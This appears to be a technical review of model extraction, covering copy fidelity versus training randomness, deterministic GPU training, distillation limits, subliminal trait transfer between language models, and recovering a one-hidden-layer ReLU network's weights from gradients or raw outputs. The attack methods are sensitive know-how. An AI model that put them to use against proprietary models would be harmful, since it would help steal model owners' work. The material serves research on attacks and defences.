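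They measured agreement on three kinds of input. The first was the test set, on which the networks were about 90% accurate. The second was adversarial examples made from the test images with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by a fixed amount in the direction that increases the victim's loss. The shift here was 25/255 of the full pixel range. The third was uniform random noise.

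| Inputs | Same weights and batch order | Same batch order only | Same initial weights only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Uniform noise | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Fixing only one seed did not raise agreement on any of the three sets. Fixing both raised it by only 0.3 points on the test images, but by 6.5 points on adversarial examples and 5.5 on noise. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) similarly reports that fixing the data order alone did not reduce disagreement, but fixing it together with the initial weights did.

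Jagielski and colleagues attribute the disagreement that remains with both seeds fixed to GPU arithmetic. Their paper is unclear about which networks they compared: the text describes agreement among the ten copies, but the table's caption refers to agreement with the victim. Copies trained with the same seeds differ only in their arithmetic, so the explanation would be complete if they compared copies with each other. It may be incomplete if they compared copies with the victim. A victim normally learns from the true labels and a copy from the victim's answers, so their training could diverge even with identical seeds and exact arithmetic.

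### Typical images are easier to copy

Jagielski and colleagues ranked the test images by how typical they were of their class, using several measures, and counted how many of the 90 networks agreed with the victim on each image. Agreement rose with typicality on every measure. One measure is the size of the change needed to alter an image's label, and another is how much a network's answer shifts when it trains further on held-out data. On the half of the images that were most typical by these two measures, nearly all 90 networks gave the same label.

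In Jordan's experiments, 36.2% of 60,000 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with different seeds classified one test image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. The label a network gives such images depends largely on the training run.

Rare groups are affected similarly. Zhuang and colleagues trained networks on celebrity photographs, with few positive examples among men and older people. Between runs, accuracy for older people varied up to 3.3 times as much as overall accuracy. A copy with high average fidelity may therefore be much less faithful on unusual inputs, which could matter to an attacker who wants to find the victim's mistakes.

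### How much agreement to expect

Interpreting the 93.4% requires knowing how often two networks with 90% accuracy would agree anyway. Their errors cover at most 20% of inputs, so the networks must agree on at least 80%. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of inputs. Both would be wrong on 1% and occasionally choose the same wrong label, so they would agree on slightly more than 81%.

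At 93.4% agreement, the two networks make most of their errors on the same inputs. Each is wrong on 10% of inputs, so if both are wrong on a share w, both are right on 80% + w. They also agree wherever they give the same wrong answer, so their total agreement is at most 80% + 2w. Agreement of 93.4% therefore requires w to be at least 6.7%. This means that at least two thirds of each network's errors are on inputs the other also gets wrong, compared with one tenth if the errors were independent.

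Networks trained separately on the same data also share errors, because they tend to find the same images hard. Jordan gives a short proof of an earlier result that predicts how often such networks disagree. The proof assumes that training is calibrated, which here means that among the images that, say, 30% of runs label "cat", 30% really are cats. Let q_c be the share of runs that give an image the label c. Two runs then disagree on it with probability

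Σ q_c·(1 − q_c), summed over the classes c

Under calibration, q_c, the share of runs that predict class c, is also the probability that c is the true label, so the expression for the disagreement rate also gives the error rate. For an image that 70% of runs classify as a cat and 30% as a dog, both rates are 0.7·0.3 + 0.3·0.7 = 0.42. Averaged over all images, disagreement between runs equals the error rate, so networks with 90% accuracy should agree on about 90% of inputs.

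By this rule, most of the 93.4% could have arisen without any copying. The rule is only approximate, though, as the measurements below show.

### Measurements on other networks

The table gives the disagreement between runs in three experiments, first with only the arithmetic varying and then with different seeds.

| Study | Data | Accuracy | Arithmetic only | Different seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
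| Jagielski and colleagues | Fashion-MNIST | 90% | 6.3% | 6.6% |
| Summers and Dinneen | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 10.5% | 10.7% |
| Zhuang and colleagues | ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 76.6% | 14.7% | 14.9% |

The second row fits the calibration rule well. In the other two rows, the networks agreed more often than the rule predicts. The Fashion-MNIST copies may have been more alike because they all learned from one victim's answers, but that cannot explain the ImageNet result.

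In all three experiments, arithmetic alone caused almost as much disagreement as new seeds. The two effects are not additive, because once two runs have diverged, further randomness changes little. *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets* (Morin and Willetts, 2020) found that seeds mattered somewhat more. Fixing them reduced the spread of test accuracy by about a quarter, and GPU arithmetic caused the remaining spread.

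Accuracy varies much less between training runs than individual answers do. Jordan estimates that with full-length training on CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of accuracy on new images is only 0.033 percentage points. Runs that did well on one half of the test set did hardly better than average on the other half, so a seed that scores well mostly happens to suit those particular test images. Training randomness therefore has little effect on someone who steals a model to use it, unlike an attacker who needs the copy to make the same mistakes as the victim's model.

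Runs differ more on unfamiliar data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and found that the standard deviation of their accuracy was 0.034 percentage points on similar photographs and 0.257 on sketches of the same objects. This is consistent with the low agreement that Jagielski and colleagues found on adversarial examples and noise.

Recent evidence suggests that training runs of language models become more alike as the models grow. *PolyPythias* (2025) finds largely stable performance across fifty training runs with different seeds. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (2026) compares how fifty such models, ten at each of five sizes, distribute their attention over a text. The agreement between one run and the average of the other nine is 0.78 at 14 million parameters, 0.95 at 160 million and 0.94 at 410 million. In one family of models,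 agreement falls from 0.83 on real text to 0.60 on random tokens. These figures describe the models' internal attention, so they cannot be compared directly with a fidelity of 93.4%.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds (a token is a word or part of a word). During training, the models first became more alike, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never converged again. Agreement was better for frequent words than for rare ones, much as it was better for typical images.

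Many practical models are made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing network further for a particular task. Kwok and colleagues found that fine-tuning is usually far less sensitive to small changes than training from scratch, though longer initial training made fine-tuning more sensitive for some language models. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports that the seed used in fine-tuning noticeably changes both the scores of large language models and their answers to individual test questions. An attacker who starts from the same public model as the victim may have an advantage, but the results of fine-tuning will still vary.

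### Deterministic training

GPU arithmetic is no longer a general obstacle to training identical models, although Jagielski and colleagues concluded in 2020 that it made this impossible. Jordan obtained the same network every time after fixing all the seeds. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* reports no disagreement between runs on a CPU without randomness, but the same experiment on a GPU produced different weights within 100 steps.

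Deterministic modes use slower operations that always add numbers in the same order, in place of operations whose order can vary. Summers and Dinneen reported that this reduced training speed by about 15%. Zhuang and colleagues measured GPU times between 101% and 211% of normal for ten common image networks, and up to 746% for a test network with large filters on an older GPU.

The slowdown from deterministic training has since shrunk for some large models. *DASH* (2026) reports that deterministic training is becoming standard practice in industry, although it can reduce the speed of the attention operation in language models by up to 37.9%. *FoldAttention* (2026) describes a faster deterministic method that brings a full training step of a one-billion-parameter model within 0.5% of the usual speed. Three 2,000-step runs from scratch with this method produced bit-for-bit identical weights.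 According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), the developers of DeepSeek-V4, a leading Chinese language model, made its entire training system deterministic.

A training run that is deterministic on one machine may still give a different result on another. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) finds that models trained with deterministic settings on two generations of Nvidia GPUs can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) explain some of the causes in *OPEN-1B*. One processor may round once when computing a × b + c and another twice, and different processors can produce different random numbers from the same seed. Rhyner and colleagues found that splitting an eight-billion-parameter model across four GPUs instead of two also changed some of its predictions, even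 before training began.

Donaghy and colleagues solved this by fixing the order of every addition and computing each random number directly from the seed and its position in the sequence. Anyone can now replay single steps of their training run on various kinds of hardware and check that the results match exactly. Rhyner and colleagues report that training this way takes 5.2 to 6.8 times as long as usual. Their own method avoids rounding errors within sums, so the order of the additions no longer matters. It produced identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs over 200 training steps, and increased the time per step by 12% to 61% in their larger tests.

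### What an exact rerun would require

These methods help an attacker only if the attacker knows almost everything about the victim's training. The attacker needs the original examples and their original labels, because the victim's answers don't always match those labels. The attacker also needs the architecture, all training settings, the initial weights, the exact order of the data, and every random crop or other alteration of the examples. The software and the order of additions within each sum must match too, which usually means using the same type and number of processors.

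The seed may be the easiest item to guess, because many people use simple values such as 0 or 42. But each guess requires a full training run, and a correct seed is useless if anything else is wrong. Donaghy and colleagues made their run repeatable for others by publishing the data, the code and a checkpoint every 100 steps. The owner of a secret model has no reason to do that, so deterministic training helps the owner reproduce the model but doesn't help an outsider much.

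### Is 93.4% a ceiling?

The fidelity of about 93.4% that Jagielski and colleagues report comes from one classifier on one dataset, so it does not support their general claim that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set "will be unable to exceed" it. The other measurements show how much fidelity depends on the task. In the same paper, copies of a classifier for photographed house numbers reached 97.6%.

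Variation between copies limits the average fidelity that the method used to make them can reach. Whenever two copies give different labels, at most one of them can match the victim. If copies disagree on 6.6% of inputs, their average fidelity cannot be higher than 96.7%. This experiment tested only ordinary supervised training, and a different method might produce copies that vary less.

Even without a better training method, an attacker can exceed the agreement between two runs by training several networks and taking a majority vote. Suppose 70% of runs label an image "shirt" and 30% label it "coat". Two random runs agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. The majority answer of many runs is "shirt", which matches a randomly chosen victim with probability 0.7. An attacker who has the training data can get this improvement without querying the victim. The vote will still be wrong about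 a victim that answers "coat". The attacker can learn this only from the victim's own answers, and a student trained to match them closely may do better than the vote.

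## Experiments that train a student to imitate a known teacher

In distillation experiments, researchers train the teacher themselves, so they can collect plenty of its answers. They also know its architecture, training data and weights, and can give any of these to the student. If the student still disagrees with the teacher, the researchers can change one condition at a time to find out why.

### What the student minimises

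Stanton and colleagues multiply the usual distillation loss by T², where T is the temperature, which keeps the gradient from vanishing at high temperatures. The gradient with respect to the student's raw output sⱼ is then T·(σⱼ(s/T) − σⱼ(z/T)), where s are the student's raw outputs, z are the teacher's, and σ is the softmax.

Suppose the teacher's raw outputs are 10, 2 and 0, and the student's are 10, 0 and 2. Both networks give the first class a probability of 99.96%, but the student ranks the other two classes in the wrong order. The gradient for the student's second output has size 0.0003 at T = 1 and 0.17 at T = 4, about 600 times as large. At very high temperatures the gradient becomes proportional to s − z, the difference between the student's and teacher's raw outputs, once each network's average output has been subtracted. The student then in effect fits the raw outputs by least squares.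 In their main experiments, Stanton and colleagues leave the true labels out of the loss, so the loss doesn't reward the student for being right where the teacher is wrong.

The loss is as low as possible when the two networks give the same probabilities on every training input. This says nothing about other inputs. Suppose the network has a single input x and the attacker has queried the victim at every whole number. Take a perfect copy and add

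c·[max(0, x − 0.2) + max(0, x − 0.8) − 2·max(0, x − 0.5)]

to its output. The added term is zero except between 0.2 and 0.8, so the altered student still fits every query exactly, however large c is. More queries leave less room for such errors. A small network also has few neurons to spare, and each of these bumps uses three. But a large student can usually fit the teacher's answers in many ways, and the one that training finds may depend on the seed.

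### Extraction with few queries

Jagielski and colleagues tested how much an attacker can learn from a limited number of labels supplied by the victim model. They attacked two image classifiers, one for CIFAR-10 (95.75% accurate) and one for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers (97.36%). The attacker had all the training images but none of the labels, and could have the victim label 250, 1,000 or 4,000 of them. One attack trained the student only on the labelled images, and the other used MixMatch, which also trains on the student's own predictions for the unlabelled images. The table gives accuracy, then fidelity, in per cent.

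| Data | Training | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Labelled images only | 79.25 / 79.48 | 89.47 / 89.87 | 94.25 / 94.71 |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82 / 96.38 | 96.87 / 97.45 | 97.07 / 97.61 |
| CIFAR-10 | Labelled images only | 53.35 / 53.61 | 73.47 / 73.96 | 86.51 / 87.37 |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98 / 88.79 | 90.63 / 91.39 | 93.29 / 93.99 |

MixMatch with 250 queries beat ordinary training with 4,000 on both datasets. Fidelity rose steadily with the number of queries, so at these budgets the students were limited mainly by a lack of data.

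Fidelity exceeds accuracy by less than one point in every cell, which limits how many of the victim's mistakes the copies can have learned. In the last cell, the gap is 0.70 points. It equals w − r, where w is the percentage of images on which the copy repeats the victim's wrong answer and r is the percentage on which the copy is right and the victim is wrong. The victim is wrong on 4.25% of images, so w + r cannot exceed 4.25 and w cannot exceed about 2.5. The copy therefore repeats between about 16% and 58% of the victim's mistakes.

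Their larger attack targeted a network with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion Instagram images. Using public ImageNet images, the attacker trained one set of copies on the victim's answers and another on the dataset's own labels. Some copies also learned to tell how far an unlabelled image had been rotated, which helps a network learn from images without labels. The results below are for the larger of two student architectures. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose true class is among the network's five highest-ranked classes, and top-5 fidelity presumably uses the victim's label instead.

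| Images used | Dataset's labels (accuracy / fidelity) | Victim's answers (accuracy / fidelity) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.50 / 84.96 | 84.81 / 86.36 |
| 10%, with rotations | 85.10 / 86.29 | 86.17 / 88.16 |
| 100% | 93.70 / 95.11 | 94.26 / 96.24 |

A network trained with about 1.3 million queries to the victim reached 96.24% fidelity, only 1.13 points above the 95.11% reached by a network that never queried it.

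### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Jagielski and colleagues also tried giving the student more information about each input. If O is the victim and Ô the copy, gradient matching minimises

Σ H(O(xᵢ), Ô(xᵢ)) + α·‖∇O(xᵢ) − ∇Ô(xᵢ)‖²

where H is the cross-entropy and α sets the weight of the second term. The gradients here are with respect to the input, so they describe how the victim's answer would change if the image changed slightly. In a preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, this raised fidelity from 95% to 96.5%.

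Both figures are higher than the 93.4% from the seed experiment on the same dataset, but they cannot be compared with it directly because the paper gives no architecture, number of queries or victim accuracy for this test. Something other than the gradients must also have differed, since the copy trained without them already reached 95%. The 1.5-point gain from gradients is therefore meaningful only relative to that 95%. Still, the test shows that copies on Fashion-MNIST can exceed 93.4%, and that gradients can improve a copy even when the victim's seeds are unknown.

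Prediction services do not normally return gradients. An attacker with access to precise outputs could estimate them by changing one pixel at a time, but a Fashion-MNIST image has 784 pixels, so this would take hundreds of queries per image.

### Students that cannot match an identical teacher

Stanton and colleagues first show a case where imitation works. They trained LeNet-5, a small image classifier, on only 200 handwritten digits, so it was only about 85% accurate. They then distilled it into a student with the same architecture, using 60,000 digits and up to 698,000 further images of handwritten characters. With enough images, the student agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images. By the calibration rule, two separately trained networks of this accuracy would agree on only about 85%. The student must therefore have learned nearly all of the teacher's mistakes, so training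 randomness did not prevent a close copy.

The same approach failed with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. Even after the researchers added synthetic images to the training set, teacher and student agreed on less than 80% of test images. The student had the same architecture as the teacher, so it was able to represent the teacher's function. The researchers found similar gaps with another architecture, on ImageNet and on film reviews.

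They then tested whether the student needed more or different data. For these tests, the teacher was five ResNet-56 networks whose predictions they averaged. With ordinary cropping and flipping of the images and T = 4, the student agreed with the teacher on 84.5% of test images, and the best of many ways of altering the images raised this only to 86%. Students trained to imitate a different teacher often did nearly as well. They also trained the teacher on half of the data and distilled it on the other half, in case the teacher's answers on its own training images were unrepresentative. This improved fidelity slightly, but the best agreement was still about 85%.

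More varied data also made the training task harder. With 50,000 synthetic images, an identical student agreed with its teacher on 95% of the images it had trained on. With the heaviest image alterations, agreement fell to 60%. These students failed to fit the teacher's answers even during training, so overfitting does not explain their errors on new images.

To study this failure, the researchers turned to the smaller ResNet-20 and replaced a component that can make two networks with identical weights give different answers. After 300 passes through the data, the student agreed with the teacher on 79% of training images. After 5,000 passes, agreement was still only 83.3%. They then started the student partway between random weights and the teacher's final weights:

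θ_start = λ·θ_teacher + (1 − λ)·θ_random

With λ at 0.25 or below, the student ended up at a poor solution. At λ = 0.375, agreement jumped to almost 100%. So a perfect solution existed, but the optimiser could reach it only from a nearby starting point.

An attacker does not have the teacher's final weights, so the researchers also tried giving the student only the teacher's initial weights. This made no measurable difference. Average agreement on test images was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% for students that started from other random weights.

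This is good evidence against initial weights as the cause, but it does not rule out other sources of randomness. The students did not share the teacher's batch order, and fixing only one seed also had no effect in the Fashion-MNIST seed experiment. Teacher and student also learned from different labels, so their weights would have diverged even with every seed fixed.

### Training for much longer

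If poor optimisation keeps a student from matching its teacher, longer training should help. In *Knowledge distillation*, Beyer, Zhai and colleagues (2021) compressed a large image classifier into a ResNet-50, a network that needs about a tenth of the computation. They gave teacher and student the same crop of each image, blended pairs of images to create new inputs, and trained for far longer than usual. On four smaller datasets the student reached the teacher's accuracy, and they saw no overfitting even after a million passes. On ImageNet, the student's accuracy rose from 80.30% after 300 passes to 82.31% after 9,600, close to the teacher's 83.0%.

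The results fit the view that both data and optimisation matter. When the researchers computed the teacher's answer once per image and reused it for every crop, the student reached a much lower training loss but did worse on new images, because it had matched the teacher closely on too small a set. With Shampoo, a more powerful optimiser, the student needed 1,200 passes to reach the accuracy it reached after 4,800 with the standard optimiser.

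Beyer and colleagues measured only accuracy. Given their ImageNet figures, the student and teacher could disagree on anywhere from 0.7% to 34.7% of images. Stanton and colleagues also tried identical crops, blended images and longer training, which improved the student's accuracy but left a large gap in its agreement with the teacher.

Longer distillation may also help language models less. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports that, with enough text, distillation from the best-suited teacher matches ordinary training on the same amount of text, and that distillation from other teachers does worse. This comparison is also about performance, so it does not show how closely the students matched their teachers.

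### Recovering individual neurons

The sudden improvement at λ = 0.375 suggests that an attacker could estimate the victim's weights roughly and then train the student from that estimate. Xiao, Hu and colleagues (2025) build an attack on this idea in *Unlocking High-Fidelity Learning*. They first tested ordinary imitation using ActiveThief, an attack that picks informative images to query. It reached only 94.25% fidelity on a CIFAR classifier, even with the victim's architecture, initial weights, training data and optimiser settings. Xiao and colleagues blame the training method, which they say teaches the student the task rather than the particular model.

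The alternative, MEBooster, works in three stages. First, it uses some queries to estimate the weights of the victim's lower layers from statistics of the victim's outputs, and starts a student from these estimates. The student has more neurons per layer than the victim, so it can hold several estimates at once. Then an existing extraction attack trains the student. Finally, the student trains again on all the queries together, because the early queries had less influence during the attack.

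The method relies on a theory of when a student's neuron will come to match one of the victim's. This depends on how many training inputs lie close to the boundary of the victim's neuron while the student's neuron is active. Far from its boundary, a ReLU neuron is linear or zero, so other neurons can easily imitate it. Close to the boundary, the victim's output has a crease that reveals the neuron. Xiao and colleagues report that MEBooster raised the fidelity of existing attacks by up to 58.10%, though gains this large are possible only where the original attack did badly. They could also make a victim harder to copy by training it to have larger weights, so a victim's resistance to imitation depends on more than its seeds.

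*Expand-and-Cluster* (2023) goes further and recovers a teacher's weights almost exactly by training alone. The method trains several students that are larger than the teacher. Extra neurons make it easier for training to reach a loss of nearly zero, but they also leave the student with more neurons than it needs. For example, a student can replace one teacher neuron by two with the same incoming weights:

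a·max(0, w·x + b) = a₁·max(0, w·x + b) + a₂·max(0, w·x + b), with a₁ + a₂ = a

Other surplus neurons may cancel each other out. These are likely to differ between students, while the teacher's neurons should appear in every student that fits well. The method therefore groups similar neurons from all the students and builds a network from the groups that recur. The randomness of training helps the attacker distinguish the teacher's neurons from those that arose by chance.

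In the simplest tests, the teacher had 4 inputs and 4 hidden neurons, and the students had 4 to 32 hidden neurons. The method also worked on a network trained on MNIST with three hidden layers of 30 neurons each, which used an activation function the paper calls g instead of ReLU. The reconstructed networks' raw outputs differed from the teachers' by about 0.0001, and the number of neurons was almost always right. The method failed for a small fraction of teachers, and it needs the teacher's probabilities, not just its labels. These networks are tiny by modern standards, but the method can copy them almost exactly without the teacher's seeds.

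### Does a shared starting point help?

Stanton and colleagues found no benefit from sharing initial weights, but other experiments found a large one. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to the trait.

A simple experiment uses a digit classifier with 13 outputs, ten for the digits and three auxiliary outputs with no meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, with no training on its auxiliary outputs. The student starts from the same initial weights as the teacher and learns only to match the three auxiliary outputs on images of random noise. It never receives a digit image, a label or any of the teacher's ten digit outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student still classified more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly.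 Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and found an average accuracy of 55.3%, compared with about 10% for guessing. Single runs ranged from 26% to 76%.

In a similar experiment, *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) obtained 75.16% with shared initial weights and 9.52% with different ones.

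The reason is easiest to see if both networks take a single small step. Let the teacher change its weights by v, a step that lowers its loss on digits. Its auxiliary outputs then change by Jv, where J holds the derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. The student is still at the common starting point, so the gap it has to close is exactly Jv. A gradient step to close it moves the student's weights by a positive multiple of JᵀJv, and

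v · JᵀJv = ‖Jv‖² ≥ 0.

So the student's step never points away from the teacher's. Since the teacher's step lowered the loss on digits, the student's step either lowers it or leaves it unchanged.

Suppose a teacher and a student both start with two weights at (0, 0), and the auxiliary output is the sum of the weights. If the teacher moves by v = (1, −0.5), its auxiliary output becomes 0.5. The student matches this output by raising both weights equally. This moves its second weight in the opposite direction from the teacher's, but the step still has a positive dot product with v because 1 − 0.5 is positive. If the student instead starts at (2, 0), its auxiliary output is already 2, so it has to lower both weights equally, and its step has a negative dot product with v.

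The argument covers only the first step of training. Kitkana and Arora found that the two gradients were almost perpendicular during training but slightly aligned on 78% of steps, and these small effects added up. When they removed the part of each step that helped with digits, digit accuracy fell to 10.1%, while the loss on the auxiliary outputs followed practically the same curve. Two students can therefore match the same teacher outputs equally well and still differ by 45 points in digit accuracy.

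*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the language-model version of the experiment. Researchers tell the teacher in a prompt that it loves cats, then ask it to continue sequences of random numbers. They discard any answer that contains anything but numbers, train a student on the rest, and ask the student for its favourite animal. Li and colleagues ran this with Qwen2.5-7B as both teacher and student. The student named cats in 91.1% of answers, compared with 2.9% for a student trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference.

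Researchers disagree about whether such transfer needs a common starting point, which for language models usually means the same pretrained model:

- *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that it does, because only a model with the same internal structure can trace the patterns in the numbers back to the same preference.
- In *Beyond Owls* (2026), an improved ability to count letters passed to a student with the same base model. A student with a different base scored 9.5%, hardly more than the 9.3% of its control, although direct training on the task raised that model to 80.9%.
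- *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds weak transfer between families. After training on a million number sequences from a Qwen teacher, a Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of answers and a Llama student in a few per cent.
- *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) reports transfer in 26 of 30 pairs of different models, and concludes that neither the same initial weights nor the same data order is necessary.

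The last paper also found that the PolyPythias models released as having different initial weights did not differ in them. This makes PolyPythias weaker evidence that language models are insensitive to their initial weights.

The effect is also fragile. Nief and colleagues found that it depends on LoRA, which trains a small add-on to the model and leaves the original weights fixed. The effect was weak when the add-on was very small or very large, disappeared when they trained all the weights, and usually faded when the test prompt differed from the training prompt.

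A common starting point therefore seems to strengthen this kind of transfer considerably, though transfer also occurs without one in some models. None of these experiments measures fidelity, and a student with 55% accuracy on digits is a poor copy of a good classifier. A common starting point probably matters so much here because the teacher's visible outputs contain so little information about the trait. Stanton's students had access to the teacher's probabilities for every class, and they trained for hundreds of passes, long enough to end up far from their starting points.

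### How much fidelity varies between seeds

In Stanton and colleagues' ResNet-20 experiment, fidelity varied little from one student to the next, with a standard deviation of 0.35 points over ten trials with random initial weights. This doesn't rule out an effect of randomness, because students with similar average fidelity can still differ on individual images, as can models with similar accuracy.

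In other settings the average itself is unstable. *GraphIP-Bench* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve attacks on graph neural networks, which classify the nodes in a graph of connected items, such as products that people buy together. It measures fidelity on test nodes, averaged over three seeds. These are some of its results for a graph of computer products, with a tenth of the full query budget.

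| Attack | Fidelity (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| MEA0 | 67.3 ± 3.1 |
| DFEA_I | 73.7 ± 18.1 |
| CEGA | 36.7 ± 23.0 |
| Realistic | 67.9 ± 45.4 |

In the last row, the attack worked twice and failed once. Because fidelity cannot exceed 100%, three runs can have this mean and spread only if one copy agreed with the victim on about 16% of nodes or fewer and the other two on more than 87%. An attacker can guard against a failed run by repeating the attack several times and keeping the copy that best matches some victim answers held back from training.

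Zhao and colleagues report one overall spread per attack, so their figures do not show whether the spread came from the initial weights, the batch order or the choice of queries. The figures do show that an average over three runs can be a poor guide to the result of a single run.

### Weighing randomness against data and optimisation

These experiments suggest that copies are imperfect because of data and optimisation. LeNet-5 students exceeded 99% agreement, and *Expand-and-Cluster* recovered whole networks, both without the teacher's seeds. Neither result would be possible if unknown seeds set a general limit on imitation. The ResNet students failed to match the teacher even on their training images, which points to the optimiser. MixMatch copies kept improving with more queries.

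The seed still influences which imperfect copy the attacker gets, which is consistent with the disagreement Jagielski and colleagues measured on Fashion-MNIST. But the attacker may not need the victim's seed, because enough data and a good enough optimiser could make all seeds lead to nearly the same function. It is much less clear whether this is achievable for large networks with realistic amounts of data and compute, since thousands of passes through the data were not enough for ResNet-20.

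None of these experiments varies all three factors on the same victim. To do so, researchers could use Fashion-MNIST, the dataset the 93.4% figure comes from. They would train one victim with deterministic arithmetic, then many students with different seeds, increasing the number of queries and the length of training step by step. Another group of students would share the victim's initial weights and batch order. At each step, the researchers would measure how often the students agree with the victim on the queried images and on new images, and how often the students agree with each other.

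If students disagreed with the victim on the queried images, the optimiser would be the likely limit. If disagreement on new images shrank towards zero with more queries, whatever the seed, the likely limit would be too little data. Randomness would be a limit only if disagreement on new images levelled off well above zero even though students matched the victim almost perfectly on the queried images, and if students with the victim's seeds did clearly better than the rest.

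## Computing the weights of a network with one hidden layer, step by step

A ReLU network with one hidden layer is the simplest neural network that an attacker can copy without imitating it. Its output has a crease wherever a neuron switches on or off, and the change in slope across the crease reveals that neuron's incoming weights. The first method to use this idea needed the network's gradients, but later ones need only its outputs. Both are easier to follow on a network small enough to attack by hand, with three inputs and two hidden neurons:

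f(x) = 3·max(0, x₁ − 2x₂ + 2x₃ − 1) − max(0, 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + 1) + 0.5

The attacker can evaluate f at any input but does not know the numbers in the formula.

### Recovery from gradients

Companies that use models for medical diagnosis or hiring face growing demands to explain the models' decisions. One common explanation is a saliency map, which marks the parts of an input that matter most for the output. The simplest is the gradient of the output with respect to the input. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) showed that such explanations quickly reveal the model.

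For a linear model w·x, the gradient is w, so one query is enough. In a network with one hidden layer, the gradient is constant within each linear region, where it equals the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the active neurons. Crossing a crease adds or removes one term of this sum. Along the line (t, 0, 0), the example network has these gradients:

- (0, 0, 0) for t < −0.5
- (−2, −1, −1) for −0.5 < t < 1
- (1, −7, 5) for t > 1

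The last two differ by (3, −6, 6), which is the first neuron's incoming weights (1, −2, 2) times its outgoing weight of 3. The first two differ by (−2, −1, −1), which comes from the second neuron in the same way. The attacker cannot tell from such a difference which side of the crease the neuron is active on, so the overall sign remains unknown.

Milli and colleagues use binary search to find a crease on a random line. They then search to the right of that crease for the next one, and repeat until they have one crease for each of the h hidden neurons.

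Their theorem assumes that the network has no biases and that the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent. Independence ensures that two regions with different active neurons always have different gradients. Without it, binary search can miss creases, as it does with the three-ReLU bump. Chen, Klivans and Meka point out in *Efficiently Learning One Hidden Layer Neural Networks From Queries*, the conference version of their paper, that this assumption rules out overparameterised networks. For example, the weight vectors cannot be independent if there are more hidden neurons than inputs.

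The search can still fail if a crease lies outside the searched part of the line, or if two creases are too close together. If the search covers t from −l to l, the probability that a given crease lies outside this range is at most 2/(πl). For 100 neurons and l = 100² = 10,000, the chance that at least one crease lies outside the range is at most 0.64%. The probability that two given creases are less than ε apart is at most 4.3·(ε/c)^(2/3), where c is larger when the two weight vectors differ more in direction.

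To find the signs, Milli and colleagues write down two candidates for each neuron, one active on each side of its boundary. The output is then a sum of 2h known functions with unknown coefficients of −1, 0 or 1. They query h points in one linear region and the negatives of those points. The network has no biases, so every neuron is in the opposite state at the negatives. This gives 2h linear equations with a single solution.

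The whole method needs on the order of h·log(h/δ) gradient queries to succeed with probability 1 − δ, regardless of the number of inputs, d. This is close to the minimum, because the network has dh + h parameters and each gradient contains only d numbers. In an appendix, Milli and colleagues replace every gradient with differences between ordinary outputs. Estimating one gradient this way takes about d queries, so the total rises to the order of dh·log(h/δ).

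### Training a copy on gradients

Milli and colleagues did not implement this algorithm. They instead trained copies to match the victim's gradients as well as its answers, and measured the copies' accuracy. On MNIST, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the image, reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 ordinary queries. On CIFAR-10, the same kind of network needed 100 gradient queries instead of 10,000 ordinary ones. Two deeper networks needed about a tenth as many gradient queries as ordinary ones.

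Gradients helped even more when the attacker had no real images and sent random noise. The MNIST copy reached 84% accuracy with 10 gradient queries, but only 71% with 10,000 ordinary queries. Smoothing the saliency maps by averaging the gradients at several nearby inputs did not protect the victim model.

These savings depend on the service returning gradients. Estimating 10 MNIST gradients from outputs would take more than 7,800 queries, compared with the 1,000 that ordinary imitation needed. Later attacks have also used gradient explanations. The survey *SoK* (2026) describes one, MEGEX, that reads gradients directly from the explanations, whereas similar attacks must estimate them through repeated queries.

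### What the attack without gradients assumes

Jagielski and colleagues built the first working attack of this kind that needs only ordinary queries. It makes four assumptions:

- The hidden layer uses ReLU, so the output consists of flat pieces.
- The attacker sees the raw outputs as 64-bit numbers. The attack relies on tiny differences between outputs, so it fails if the service rounds them or returns only labels.
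- The attacker can send any real-valued input, including ones that look nothing like real data.
- There are fewer hidden neurons than inputs, and the neurons' weight vectors are linearly independent.

Jagielski and colleagues did not force the weight vectors to be independent. They argue that dependence is extremely unlikely when the network has at least 100 more inputs than hidden neurons, and they found none in practice. Carlini and colleagues, who later refined the attack, also assume that the attacker knows the architecture, which for one hidden layer means knowing the number of hidden neurons.

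In principle, unrounded probabilities can replace raw outputs, because the difference between two classes' log probabilities is the output of a ReLU network with the same hidden layer.

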